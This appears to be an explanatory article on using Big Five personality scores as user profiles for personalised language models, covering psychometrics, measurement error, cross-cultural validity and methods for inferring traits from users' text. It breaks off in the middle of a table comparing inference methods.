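# Big Five personality scores as user profiles for personalised language models

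## What the Big Five is and how it becomes a user profile

The Big Five is a model that describes personality by five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The initials spell OCEAN. A trait is a relatively lasting tendency in how someone thinks, feels and behaves, and people have each trait to different degrees. Psychologists usually measure the traits with a questionnaire that gives a score for each. Some researchers now propose giving these five scores to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that it can tailor its answers to the user.

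Suppose two people, Mara and Tom, each ask a chatbot to plan a free Saturday. Mara scores high on openness and low on extraversion. Tom scores low on openness and high on both extraversion and conscientiousness. Without any information about them, the model would probably offer both the same mix of a market, a museum and dinner out. Given their scores, it might suggest a small printmaking class for Mara and leave her evening free, and give Tom an hour-by-hour plan that runs from a morning football game to a barbecue for the whole street. The scores indicate only which kinds of day are more likely to suit each person, so the model has to guess specific activities such as printmaking or football.

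*PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of personality and preferences in language models, explains the appeal with a similar case. A friend likes to try new things, finds parties draining and avoids small talk with strangers, but once mentioned a rooftop mixer. A system that searches the friend's old messages for weekend activities will recommend the mixer. Someone who knows the friend would suggest trying something new, alone or with a few close friends. The hope is that a user's Big Five scores can help a model make similar inferences about subjects the user has never raised.

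### Where the five traits came from

The Big Five began with the lexical hypothesis, the idea that people coin words for the differences between one another that matter in daily life, so a dictionary holds a rough inventory of those differences. John, Naumann and Soto (2008), in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, trace the English-language work back to 1936, when the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 terms describing people from an unabridged dictionary. They separated lasting traits (sociable, fearful) from temporary states (afraid, elated), judgments of a person (excellent, irritating), and physical features and talents. About 4,500 of the terms described traits.

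Many of those words overlap. To find out how many distinct differences between people they describe, researchers ask a large group of people to rate themselves, or someone they know, on each word. They then compute a correlation for every pair of words. This number, from -1 to 1, measures how closely the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. People who rate themselves as talkative tend to rate themselves as outgoing too, and seldom as quiet, but ratings of talkativeness have little correlation with ratings of orderliness.

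Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that would reproduce the whole table of correlations. Each word has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the word reflects that factor. If "talkative" loads 0.8 on one factor and "energetic" loads 0.6 on the same factor, and neither loads on any other, the two words should correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The analyst keeps adding factors until further ones explain little or fail to turn up again in new samples. Researchers took a while to arrive at five factors from the results of such analyses.

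Raymond Cattell made the first serious attempt in the 1940s. Factor analysis was slow and expensive, so he first reduced the 4,500 trait words to 35 variables. He reported twelve factors, but later analysts could not reproduce those factors from his data, and two of the analysts blamed clerical errors. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalysed eight samples and reported "five relatively strong and recurrent factors and nothing more of any consequence".

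Much of the early work used Cattell's variables, so the five factors might have reflected his choice of words. Lewis Goldberg, who had named the Big Five in 1981, tested this with a list of 1,710 adjectives. He found five factors again, and they barely changed when he allowed for more. The structure was nearly the same whether people rated themselves or their peers. A later list, in *Personality Trait Descriptors* (Condon, Coughlin and Weston, 2022), has 2,818 adjectives, including Goldberg's. Meanwhile, Paul Costa and Robert McCrae had used questionnaires to identify neuroticism, extraversion and openness. In 1983 they noticed that these matched three of the five factors, and they added scales for the other two.

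The five factors replicate less consistently outside English and German. John and colleagues report that the fifth factor looks like intellect in German but like unconventionality or rebelliousness in Dutch. Two Italian teams started with the same Italian vocabulary and found different factors. Solutions with two or three factors often replicate better than those with five. John and colleagues still regard the Big Five as the best working hypothesis, and the handbook chapter *The Five-Factor Model of Personality* (2020) describes it as the dominant paradigm in personality research. For a user profile, the cross-language results suggest particular care with the score for openness, the fifth factor, because its content varies most between languages.

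The Big Five's main rival is Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee's HEXACO model, which has six factors. It adds honesty-humility, which contrasts sincere and modest people with manipulative and greedy ones, and defines agreeableness and neuroticism somewhat differently. In 2008, John and colleagues thought it was too early to judge the extra factor. A HEXACO user profile would hold six numbers, and most of what follows would apply to it unchanged.

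### The five traits and their facets

Each broad trait contains several narrower ones, which psychologists call facets. Costa and McCrae's 240-item questionnaire, the NEO PI-R, measures thirty facets. The questionnaire in Soto and John (2017), *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, measures fifteen, three for each trait, with sixty short items. The descriptions below follow the BFI-2.

The facets of openness are intellectual curiosity, aesthetic sensitivity and creative imagination. People who score high are curious about many things and come up with new ideas, while people who score low have few artistic interests and avoid philosophical discussions. Soto and John renamed the trait "open-mindedness" because people often misread "openness" as being socially open.

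The facets of conscientiousness are organisation, productiveness and responsibility. Someone high in conscientiousness keeps things tidy, works until the task is finished and meets obligations, while someone low in it leaves a mess, has trouble getting started and can be careless.

People who score high on extraversion like company (sociability), readily speak up and lead (assertiveness), and have a lot of energy and enthusiasm. Quiet people who would rather let others take charge score low.

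The facets of agreeableness are compassion, respectfulness and trust, which roughly correspond to how a person feels about others, behaves towards them and thinks of them. People who score low feel little sympathy, start arguments and suspect other people's motives.

Neuroticism is the tendency to feel negative emotions often and strongly, and its facets are anxiety, depression and emotional volatility. People who score low are relaxed and hard to upset. The BFI-2 label is "negative emotionality" because "neurotic" suggests illness in everyday speech. Other questionnaires reverse the scale and measure emotional stability. Such differences in naming are a long-standing problem in the field, and McCrae and John (1992) attribute them to historical accident, theoretical commitments and the influence of questionnaires already in print.

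Two people can have the same trait score but differ in the facets that make it up. In Soto and John's online sample of 1,000 adults, sociability and assertiveness correlated at 0.54, so they shared only about 29 per cent of their variation (the square of 0.54). A forceful person who dislikes parties and a timid one who loves them might both score in the middle on extraversion. Sociability is surely the facet that matters for planning a Saturday, and a five-number profile leaves it out.

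### From answers to a vector

Each BFI-2 item completes the phrase "I am someone who…", and the respondent rates it from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Each trait has twelve items, six describing its high end and six its low end. The scorer reverses the low-end items by subtracting the answer from 6. Mara gives a 5 to "Is sometimes shy, introverted", so that item adds 1 to her extraversion total.

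The reversal guards against acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement they are given. A respondent who answers 5 to all twelve extraversion items ends up with six 5s and six 1s, which average to 3, the middle of the scale. Without reversed items, the same respondent would look like an extreme extravert.

After reversal, Mara's twelve extraversion ratings are 2, 3, 4, 2, 2, 3, 1, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3. They add up to 30, so her average is 2.5. The scorer rescales this from the 1-to-5 range to the 0-to-1 range by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, which gives 0.375, or about 0.38.

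That number only places her on the questionnaire's scale. To compare her with other people, the scorer needs a norm group, a set of people whose scores serve as a reference. In Soto and John's online sample, the average for extraversion was 3.23 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, was 0.80. Mara's score is therefore (2.5 - 3.23) / 0.80 = -0.91 standard deviations from the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 18 per cent of the group score below her. The table shows the same calculation for her other traits.

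| Trait | Mara's average (1 to 5) | Rescaled (0 to 1) | Norm group: average (standard deviation) | Share of norm group below her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.25 | 0.81 | 3.92 (0.65) | 0.69 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.75 | 0.69 | 3.43 (0.77) | 0.66 |
| Extraversion | 2.50 | 0.38 | 3.23 (0.80) | 0.18 |
| Agreeableness | 3.50 | 0.63 | 3.68 (0.64) | 0.39 |
| Neuroticism | 3.25 | 0.56 | 3.07 (0.87) | 0.58 |

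*PerFairX* (Sah, 2025) tests film and music recommendations using the notation [O, C, E, A, N], with every score between 0 and 1. In this notation, Mara's profile is [0.81, 0.69, 0.38, 0.63, 0.56]. The last column of the table also gives scores between 0 and 1, but the same sixty answers produce [0.69, 0.66, 0.18, 0.39, 0.58]. The two vectors put her agreeableness on opposite sides of 0.5. She scores 0.63 because she agrees with the kind and trusting statements more than she disagrees with them, but 0.39 in the table because most people agree with them even more. A model that receives 0.63 alone may well wrongly treat her as unusually agreeable, so whoever supplies the vector has to state which scale it uses.

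Mara's percentile also depends on the norm group. Soto and John's online sample consisted of visitors to a personality-test website, who are presumably more curious about such things than most people. Their average openness was 3.92, compared with 3.66 for a student sample in the same study. Mara's openness would put her above about 82 per cent of the students, compared with 69 per cent of the online sample. A product for the general public needs a broader comparison group, and the questionnaire's official page, Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, has descriptive statistics from representative samples of US adults.

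### High, low and the sixteen types

Many systems simplify further and reduce each score to "high" or "low", so the five traits allow only 32 possible profiles. With a cutoff of 0.5 on the rescaled vector, Mara is high in everything except extraversion. Her neuroticism of 0.56 gets the same label as someone else's 0.98, although that person may want much more reassurance. If the cutoff is the norm group's average instead, her agreeableness changes from high to low.

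When scores follow a bell curve and are split at the average, the two-way label correlates at about 0.80 with the original score, so it keeps about 64 per cent of the variation. The label is least reliable for people near the average. With the extraversion figures above, about a quarter of the norm group score within a quarter of a point of the average, and a respondent can move that far by raising or lowering three of the twelve answers by one step each.

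Zhao and colleagues use such a cut, but on statements of preference and possible answers rather than on users. They score each one from 1 to 7 on every trait, then label scores above 4 "high", scores below 4 "low", and scores of exactly 4 "unclear". They do this to make analysis easier, which seems reasonable for sorting test questions. It is harder to defend for a person when the exact score, such as 0.56, is already available.

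Type systems treat people on either side of a cut as different kinds. The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator places each person on one side or the other of four scales, giving sixteen types with codes such as INFP. The psychologist David Keirsey grouped the sixteen into four temperaments. Trait scores bunch in the middle, so a cut there separates many people with similar scores. If people came in separate kinds, scores would form two clumps with a gap between them, and a cut through the gap would lose little information. The Myers-Briggs also has no scale for neuroticism, so a type code gives a model no information about whether the user tends to worry. Its attraction is that many people already know their four-letter code and can type it in.

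### Other things called a personality vector

In this literature, a "personality vector" may be a user's five scores, as above, or a trait profile of the personality a model displays. Researchers produce the second kind by giving the model a personality questionnaire or judging the tone of its replies. This profile covers the same five traits as Mara's but contains no information about her.

The phrase is also used about a model's internal workings. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and some researchers look for a direction in them that corresponds to a trait. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had the model Llama 3.3 70B answer a fifty-item Big Five questionnaire in the role of each of 406 fictional characters. They then recorded the model's activations as it took on those characters, and fitted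 a line that predicts each trait score from them. Adding the resulting direction to the activations changed which statements the model picked to describe itself, but had little effect on its open-ended writing. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) examined a smaller model, in which each direction consists of 3,584 numbers.

A developer can put Mara's five scores into a prompt without editing the model's activations, and editing the activations requires no information about Mara. From here on, "trait profile" and "personality vector" both mean a user's five scores.

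### What the proposal assumes

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. This preference training makes the model far more useful, but it pools many raters' judgements, so the model drifts towards answers that suit people on average. Personalised alignment aims to fit a model's behaviour to an individual's preferences instead. The obvious sources of information about those preferences are what users say they want and what they have said before. These records grow long and may contain nothing about the subject at hand, whereas a trait profile is short and has at least some bearing on almost any request.

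Whether Mara's profile is worth using depends on five claims. The first is that the scores are meaningful. Her 0.38 for extraversion should reflect a real and lasting difference between her and other people, so the score has to be reliable (sufficiently free from random error) and valid (supported by evidence that it measures extraversion). The second is that the scores can be inferred from what she writes. Few people will rate sixty statements before asking for a weekend plan, but this claim is unnecessary for anyone who does. The third is that a model can use the scores, so that the plan changes sensibly when they change. The fourth is that the scores predict her preferences, since an introvert may still want to spend this particular Saturday at a street party. The fifth is that adapting to the scores benefits her, which is a stricter test than whether she likes the answer.

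## What a trait score measures and how much error it carries

If Mara answered the sixty items again next month, her extraversion average would probably not be 2.50. She might misread an item or remember a recent tiring party. Psychologists therefore treat a score as the sum of a true score and a random error that differs each time. The true score is the average she would get over endless repetitions. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from differences in their true scores. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the number as extraversion and using it for a given purpose, such as planning her Saturday.

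### Estimating reliability

Nobody can observe a true score, so researchers estimate reliability from the agreement between repeated measurements. Internal consistency treats the items for one trait as the repetitions. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r̄. When the items have similar spreads,

alpha = k × r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

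More items raise alpha because their random errors partly cancel out. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used the ten-item BFI-10, which has two items per trait. Their 518 adults included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and first-year students, and they used the scores to judge models that read interview transcripts. Alpha ranged from 0.429 for openness to 0.693 for conscientiousness. Alphas for the sixty-item BFI-2 were much higher, at 0.83 to 0.90 in the online sample that supplied Mara's norms. Yang and Li (2026), in *From direct scoring to cue integration*, found 0.82 to 0.89 for the Chinese version.

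For openness, nearly all of that gap comes from the number of items. The BFI-10's two openness items have an alpha of 0.429, which implies that they correlate at about 0.27. The BFI-2's twelve have an alpha of 0.84, which implies an average correlation of 0.30, only slightly higher. Twelve items with an average correlation of 0.27 would reach an alpha of 0.82.

Retest reliability is the correlation between two sets of scores from the same people on different occasions. The interval has to be long enough for people to forget their answers but short enough that their personalities have not changed. *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100* favours an interval of about two weeks, though many published figures come from longer ones.

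Over eight weeks, the English BFI-10 had retest correlations from 0.65 for openness to 0.79 for extraversion, according to *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories*. These correlations are well above the alphas because the two items for each trait deliberately cover different facets, according to *Big Five Personality Traits Predict Successful Transitions From School to Vocational Education*. For example, one openness item concerns artistic interests and the other imagination. A keen painter who seldom daydreams scores high on the first and low on the second, which lowers alpha, but she may well give the same answers two months later.

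Retest reliability better indicates whether a person's score will repeat, while alpha is more relevant to anyone trying to infer that person's overall openness from two narrow questions. Both are poor in some samples. Among the college students in *Who feels like they belong?*, the BFI-10's openness scale had alphas of 0.22 and 0.34 and a retest reliability of 0.53.

### What error does to correlations and to one person's score

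Suppose a researcher correlates two scores, x and y. Their random errors do not rise and fall together, so on average they add nothing to the joint movement that a correlation measures. They do widen the spread of each score, and the formula for a correlation divides by those spreads. The result is attenuation, a correlation weaker than the one between the true scores:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

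Even a perfect predictor of openness, with a true correlation of 1 and no error of its own, would have an observed correlation of only 1 × √(1 × 0.429) = 0.65 with the openness scores in the interview study, because those scores have a reliability of 0.429.

The same split between true score and error shows how uncertain one person's score is. If a share of the variance equal to 1 − reliability is error, the standard deviation of the error is

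standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

For openness in the interview study, the standard deviation was 0.63, so the standard error is 0.63 × √0.571 = 0.48. When errors follow a bell curve, 95 per cent of them fall within 1.96 standard errors, which gives a band of about ±0.93 on a 1-to-5 scale. For someone with an average score, that band runs from roughly the 7th to the 93rd percentile of the sample. The table shows the same calculation for other scales and reliability estimates.

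| Scale | SD | Reliability | Highest correlation for a perfect predictor | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-10 openness | 0.63 | 0.429 (alpha) | 0.65 | ±0.93 |
| BFI-10 openness | 0.63 | 0.65 (retest, from another sample) | 0.81 | ±0.73 |
| BFI-10 conscientiousness | 1.30 | 0.693 (alpha) | 0.83 | ±1.41 |
| BFI-2 openness, online sample | 0.65 | 0.84 (alpha) | 0.92 | ±0.51 |
| BFI-2 openness, students | 0.64 | 0.76 (retest) | 0.87 | ±0.61 |
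| BFI-2 conscientiousness, online sample | 0.77 | 0.88 (alpha) | 0.94 | ±0.52 |

On the BFI-10, conscientiousness has a higher reliability than openness but also a wider error band. This happens because reliability compares error with the spread of scores, and the people in the interview study differed far more in conscientiousness than in openness. The scale therefore ranks them better on conscientiousness, even though its error in points is larger.

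Noise also makes extreme scores misleading. The average openness score in the interview study was 3.35. If someone scores 4.5, the best estimate of their true score is 3.35 + 0.429 × (4.5 − 3.35) = 3.84, because a score that high is probably partly due to chance. An assistant that receives the raw 4.5 will tend to adapt too much.

Researchers can reverse the attenuation formula to estimate what a correlation would be without measurement error. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, compared inferred scores with another ten-item questionnaire, the TIPI. For openness, the correlation was 0.20 and alpha was 0.42, so the corrected correlation is 0.20 / √0.42 = 0.31. Using the TIPI's published six-week retest correlation for openness, 0.62, would give only 0.25. The size of the correction therefore depends a good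 deal on which reliability estimate the researcher picks. The corrected figure also assumes a questionnaire without error, whereas an application has to work with scores that contain it.

### Evidence that the scores measure the traits

Repeatability alone proves little. Shoe size is a very reliable number, and nobody would read it as extraversion.

Convergent validity is how closely scores agree with other measures of the same trait. BFI-2 scores correlate on average at 0.92 with scores on the original BFI, which shares many of its items, and at 0.72 with scores on the much longer NEO PI-R. Discriminant validity is how distinct scores are from measures of other traits. Correlations between different BFI-2 traits average 0.20 in absolute value in the online sample, and the largest is −0.34, between extraversion and neuroticism. Predictive validity is how well scores predict something outside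 the questionnaire. In the study of school leavers, for example, BFI-10 scores predicted who moved successfully into vocational training.

Agreement between two questionnaires is weaker evidence than it seems when the same person fills in both. Zhu and colleagues point out that self-reports partly reflect a person's self-image, so a model that reproduces them has predicted how people describe themselves. For example, someone may call herself shy because she grew up with a very outgoing sister.

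Ratings by people who know her would help to separate the two. In the BFI-2's student sample, 184 students had a friend, partner or other acquaintance rate them. These ratings correlated with the students' own at 0.69 for extraversion but 0.42 for openness, and at 0.56 on average. *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, with 921 people, found 0.63 to 0.72 for four traits and 0.42 for openness. *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality* reports a lower usual range in other work, 0.30 to 0.55. Observers agree more about traits that are easy to see and carry little praise or blame, as *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* notes of extraversion.

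Random error accounts for only a small part of the disagreement between self-reports and acquaintances' reports. If both had a reliability of 0.85, correcting for error would raise an agreement of 0.42 to 0.49. Ashton and Lee (2025) report that close acquaintances give much the same average scores as people give themselves, although people tend to rate their own openness higher, so general self-flattery does not explain the disagreement either. Friends see behaviour, while the person knows about private interests and fantasies, so low agreement on openness does not prove the self-report wrong. Acquaintances' ratings are still valuable for predicting behaviour. Connelly and Ones (2010), who pooled ratings of 44,178 people in *An other perspective on personality*, argue that psychologists badly underuse them.

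The way people answer questionnaires also affects their scores. The BFI-2's reversed items cancel out a tendency to agree with everything, but not a wish to look good. Yang and Li gave their questionnaire during workplace training, and 47 per cent of participants scored in the lowest range for neuroticism and 7 per cent in the highest. They suspect that the setting encouraged people to describe themselves as their workplace would like them to be. People who fill in a questionnaire for an assistant supplied by their employer have the same incentive.

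### Life outcomes, facets and single items

Trait scores predict happiness, school performance, work outcomes and mortality. Most correlations between a single trait and one of these outcomes are modest, often between 0.1 and 0.3. At a correlation of 0.2, the person with the higher trait score also has the higher outcome in about 56 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Some correlations are much stronger. Across about 22,000 people, neuroticism correlated with loneliness at 0.60 to 0.70 after researchers combined self-ratings with ratings by others and removed random error.

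Several traits together predict outcomes better than a single trait does. The BFI-2's developers tested it on twenty criteria, including students' reports of their own recent behaviour, their well-being and other people's ratings of how likeable they were. Together, the five trait totals explained 27 per cent of the variation in each criterion on average. However, sixteen of the criteria were self-reports, so the students' self-image probably influenced both sets of answers and inflated that figure.

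Short scales predict outcomes better than their alphas suggest. The school-leaver study cites evidence that the BFI-10 predicts a broad range of outcomes as well as much longer questionnaires do. This is possible because its retest reliability is nearly as high, averaging about 0.75 compared with 0.80 for the longer BFI-2. The attenuation formula implies that this difference lowers any correlation by only 3 per cent.

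A five-number profile discards the facets, which loses some predictive power. The BFI-2's fifteen facet scores explained 33 per cent of the variation in the same criteria, six points more than the five totals. Ten extra predictors will always fit a limited sample somewhat better by chance, and with samples of 179 to 439 people, chance could account for two or three of those points. The developers argue that the number of predictors cannot explain the whole gain, because ten facet scores from the older questionnaire hardly improved on its five totals. The rest of the gain is plausible because a total can hide differences between facets. Power-seeking behaviour, for example, was associated mainly with the assertiveness facet of extraversion, which the total combines with sociability.

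The same reasoning applies to single items. A trait total is a sum of its items, so a formula that gives every item its own weight fits the original sample at least as well as one that uses totals. Whether it predicts better for new people depends on whether the sample was large enough to estimate sixty weights, and a service with many users could probably collect enough data. A developer who already has Mara's sixty answers has little reason to keep only the five totals.

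### How far the structure travels

Designers of personalised software often treat the Big Five as universal. *Personalizing Mobile Apps for Health Behavioral Change According to Personality* (2026) cites a study that recovered the five factors in 50 cultures, though the participants were mainly students. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* reports that a short Big Five questionnaire also worked well in large, nearly representative samples from 19 countries.

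Whether a questionnaire works across cultures depends on the level of comparison. Configural invariance requires the same items to group together in each culture. Metric invariance requires each item to reflect its trait equally strongly in every culture. Scalar invariance also requires people with the same trait level to give the same answers wherever they live, and researchers can compare average scores across cultures only if it holds. The 19-country study achieved the first two but not full scalar invariance. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 233 publications and found no instrument with full scalar invariance across cultures. For the BFI-10, the evidence did not support invariance across countries, and openness was repeatedly the weakest factor.

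A Chinese respondent may endorse an agreeableness item about being helpful and unselfish partly because of *renqing*, a set of social norms that requires generosity towards others. A norm table based on respondents from one country can therefore rank a user from another country wrongly, even if everyone answers honestly.

A Big Five profile leaves out some traits that matter in particular cultures. A Chinese inventory has a factor called interpersonal relatedness, which covers saving face, keeping harmony and returning favours. A South African inventory replaces agreeableness with separate positive and negative social dispositions. Those scores might well be more useful than openness to an assistant helping someone write to an offended uncle.

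Researchers have failed to recover the five factors in some small-scale societies. *Personality traits across countries* reports that they found only two, prosociality and industriousness, among illiterate indigenous farmers in the Amazon, although the article argues for similarity across countries overall. One explanation is that the questionnaire doesn't work well in these societies. *Collecting quantitative experimental data from a non-WEIRD population* reports that most participants in rural Sierra Leone struggled with rating scales. Many answered only "yes" or "no", pointed to the ends of the scale, or chose a number that contradicted their spoken explanation. The 19-country study is consistent with this explanation, since reliability was higher in countries with higher educational achievement.

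The other explanation is that personality itself has fewer dimensions there. *Unusual Configurations of Personality Traits Indicate Multiple Patterns of Their Coalescence* raises the possibility that all five emerge only in sufficiently complex societies. Results from Burkina Faso don't clearly support either explanation. In *Personality and Personality Disorders in Urban and Rural Africa*, answers in the Mooré language suggested three or four dimensions. When the researchers extracted five anyway, neuroticism matched the standard factor at 0.95 but agreeableness only at 0.72. Most chatbot users can read and are used to rating things on a screen, so the Amazonian result is a smaller problem for their profiles than the lack of comparable norms.

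### Causes or summaries

Psychologists have disagreed about whether a trait like introversion can explain why Mara avoids parties. In Costa and McCrae's five-factor theory, it can. The theory defines traits as basic tendencies, which are inherent dispositions that cannot be measured directly but produce a person's habits, attitudes and questionnaire answers. Gordon Allport, whose dictionary work began the English-language search for traits, held that traits common to everyone are abstractions that describe an average person and no actual individual. *If Gordon Allport was right* (2025) presents new questionnaire data that support his view.

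Traits are moderately heritable, people largely keep their rank order over time, and genetic data from Japan, Germany and Canada show nearly the same five-factor structure. Defenders of the view that traits cause behaviour reasonably cite this evidence, but the findings do not settle the matter. If genes influence many separate habits, a summary of those habits will be heritable too.

Factor analysis also cannot show whether a single cause underlies a trait. Sociable behaviours would correlate if they shared a cause, but they would also correlate if they reinforced each other, for example if going to parties led to friendships, friends sent more invitations and practice made conversation easier. Attempts to find the causes in the brain have not helped so far. The meta-analysis *Nothing to see here* found no structural brain differences linked to any of the five traits, though the traits could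 still be linked to differences in how brains function.

The five factors are derived from differences between people, and some critics conclude that they cannot describe any one person. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* (2023) rejects that conclusion as too strong, but accepts that a structure could hold in every culture without holding in every person.

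The dispute affects how widely an assistant can apply a score. If a trait is a cause, whatever keeps Mara away from parties should also shape how she likes to learn Spanish, so the assistant may reasonably apply her score to subjects that no questionnaire covers. If a trait is a summary, her 0.38 is an average over the situations in the questionnaire items. The assistant then needs separate evidence about how she likes to learn Spanish, and her past choices should outweigh her score. Designing for the summary reading seems safer because it means checking each new use of the score, which a careful developer would do under the causal reading too.

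### When are two profiles close?

Once users are points in a five-dimensional space, a system can find people similar to Mara and recommend what they liked. The simplest measure is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on the five traits. This assumes that one point means the same on every trait and that the traits are uncorrelated.

In the interview study, standard deviations ranged from 0.63 for openness to 1.30 for conscientiousness. With raw scores, conscientiousness would supply about 28 per cent of the average squared distance between two participants and openness under 7 per cent, even though nobody chose to weight them differently. Dividing each difference by the trait's standard deviation removes this unintended weighting, but it does not guarantee that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 4 to 5. Scores from different sources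 may also not be comparable. Yang and Li had a language model rate people from 1 to 9 and converted the ratings to the questionnaire's range, but they warn that models and people probably do not use the two scales in equivalent ways.

Correlated traits need another adjustment. Extraversion and neuroticism correlate at −0.34 in the BFI-2's online sample, and *Machine‐Learning Decomposition Identifies a Big Two Structure in Human Personality* (2026) shows how far such overlap can go: its two-factor solution merges extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness into one factor. The Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account. For two traits, with differences z₁ and z₂ in standard deviations and a correlation r between the traits,

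distance² = (z₁² + z₂² − 2 × r × z₁ × z₂) / (1 − r²)

Suppose two other users, Ana and Ben, match Mara on everything except extraversion and neuroticism. To keep the arithmetic short, the table uses only those two traits, with the online sample's standard deviations of 0.80 and 0.87 respectively.

| User | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Straight-line distance from Mara | Distance in standard deviations | Mahalanobis distance |
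|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 2.50 | 3.25 | – | – | – |
| Ana | 3.50 | 2.25 | 1.41 | 1.70 | 1.47 |
| Ben | 3.25 | 4.00 | 1.06 | 1.27 | 1.57 |

Ben is closer to Mara by the first two measures, and Ana is closer by the third. Ana is more outgoing and calmer than Mara. Those two differences usually go together, so the third measure discounts the overlap between them. Ben is more outgoing and more anxious than Mara, which is a rarer combination, so the third measure places him further away. Cosine similarity, which is common in machine learning, compares only the direction of vectors, so it would treat Mara as identical to someone whose five rescaled scores were each half of hers.

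None of these formulas includes information about which outings people enjoy on Saturdays, so the right weights can come only from data on people's choices. If anxiety is unrelated to which outings people enjoy, neuroticism should have a weight of zero.

Measurement error limits every version. The BFI-2's retest correlations imply that a typical student who repeats the questionnaire after eight weeks will get a profile about 0.95 points from their first in straight-line distance, while two students picked at random are about 2.1 points apart. In a service with a million users, thousands of strangers would probably have profiles closer to Mara's current one than the profile from her next set of answers would be.

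## Inferring trait scores from a user's words

Many people have never filled in a personality questionnaire but have typed a lot into a chatbot, and a language model can estimate their Big Five scores from that text. Researchers judge these estimates by correlating them with self-reports from the same people. The correlations vary widely, and on one set of interviews they ranged from −0.14 to 0.72, depending on the trait and the method.

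### From text to numbers

The simplest method is zero-shot prompting, in which a researcher gives a model the text and asks for a score on each of the five traits. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) gave GPT-4 chat transcripts and asked it to rate the user from 1 to 5 on each trait. They told it to consider how people respond to questions and what they share about themselves, and accepted only whole numbers. They asked three times for each transcript and averaged the answers.

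Averaging helps because a model's answer varies from one run to the next. Marengo and colleagues had GPT-4o score each of 1,214 Italian Facebook users ten times from their posts. A single run had a reliability between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the trait and the year of the posts, while the average of ten runs had a reliability of at least 0.95. Reliability here means only that the model would give the same posts nearly the same score again.

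In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), Peters and Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 infer trait scores from each person's last 200 Facebook status updates. These older models could take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Peters and Matz gave them the updates in batches of 20 and averaged the scores. The correlation with self-reports averaged 0.29, a respectable result for models not trained for the task.

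A variant called chain-of-thought prompting has the model reason about the emotional tone and wording of the text before it gives a score. It has made little difference so far. When Zhu and colleagues tried it with GPT-5 mini, the correlation for conscientiousness went from 0.158 to 0.155.

A model can also guess how the user would answer each item in the questionnaire, and the usual scoring key then turns the answers into trait scores. This is sensible because signs of laziness are probably easier to find in a text than signs of low conscientiousness in general. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested three models this way on interview transcripts. GPT-4.1 mini did best, but its highest correlation for any item was only 0.27, for "tends to be lazy". When they asked it directly for trait scores, its highest correlation was 0.25,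 for conscientiousness. All three models produced negative correlations for "has few artistic interests". The interviews were about stressful events and how people coped with them, so most participants probably had no reason to mention art.

The two remaining methods need training data, meaning texts from people who have also filled in a questionnaire. One of them starts from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, such that texts with similar content get similar lists. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large produces 3,072 numbers for each transcript. A regression then looks for weights that turn those numbers into a trait score:

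predicted score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂

With more weights than people, a regression can match the training scores perfectly and still fail on anyone new. Zhu and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which picks the weights that minimise

sum of squared errors + α × (sum of squared weights)

The second term penalises large weights, so the regression relies less on chance patterns in the training sample. A higher α strengthens the penalty.

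Fine-tuning changes the language model itself. The trainer shows the model a transcript, compares its output with the person's actual scores, and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a million in all, LoRA at rank 8 learns 16,000 numbers, arranged in two tables of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, and adds the product of these tables to the original.

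### All four approaches on the same interviews

Zhu and colleagues compared prompting, embeddings, LoRA and full supervised fine-tuning on transcripts from the 518 adults whose ten-item questionnaire scores appeared earlier. Each person answered three to five prompts, with up to three minutes for each, and the transcripts averaged 2,955 words. For the methods that need training, they set aside 20 per cent of the sample (about 104 people) as a test set. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini twice with identical settings.

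| Trait | GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | RoBERTa-base, LoRA (rank 8) | text-embedding-3-large, ridge regression | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.06 | −0.09, −0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.69, 0.72 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.39, 0.17 |
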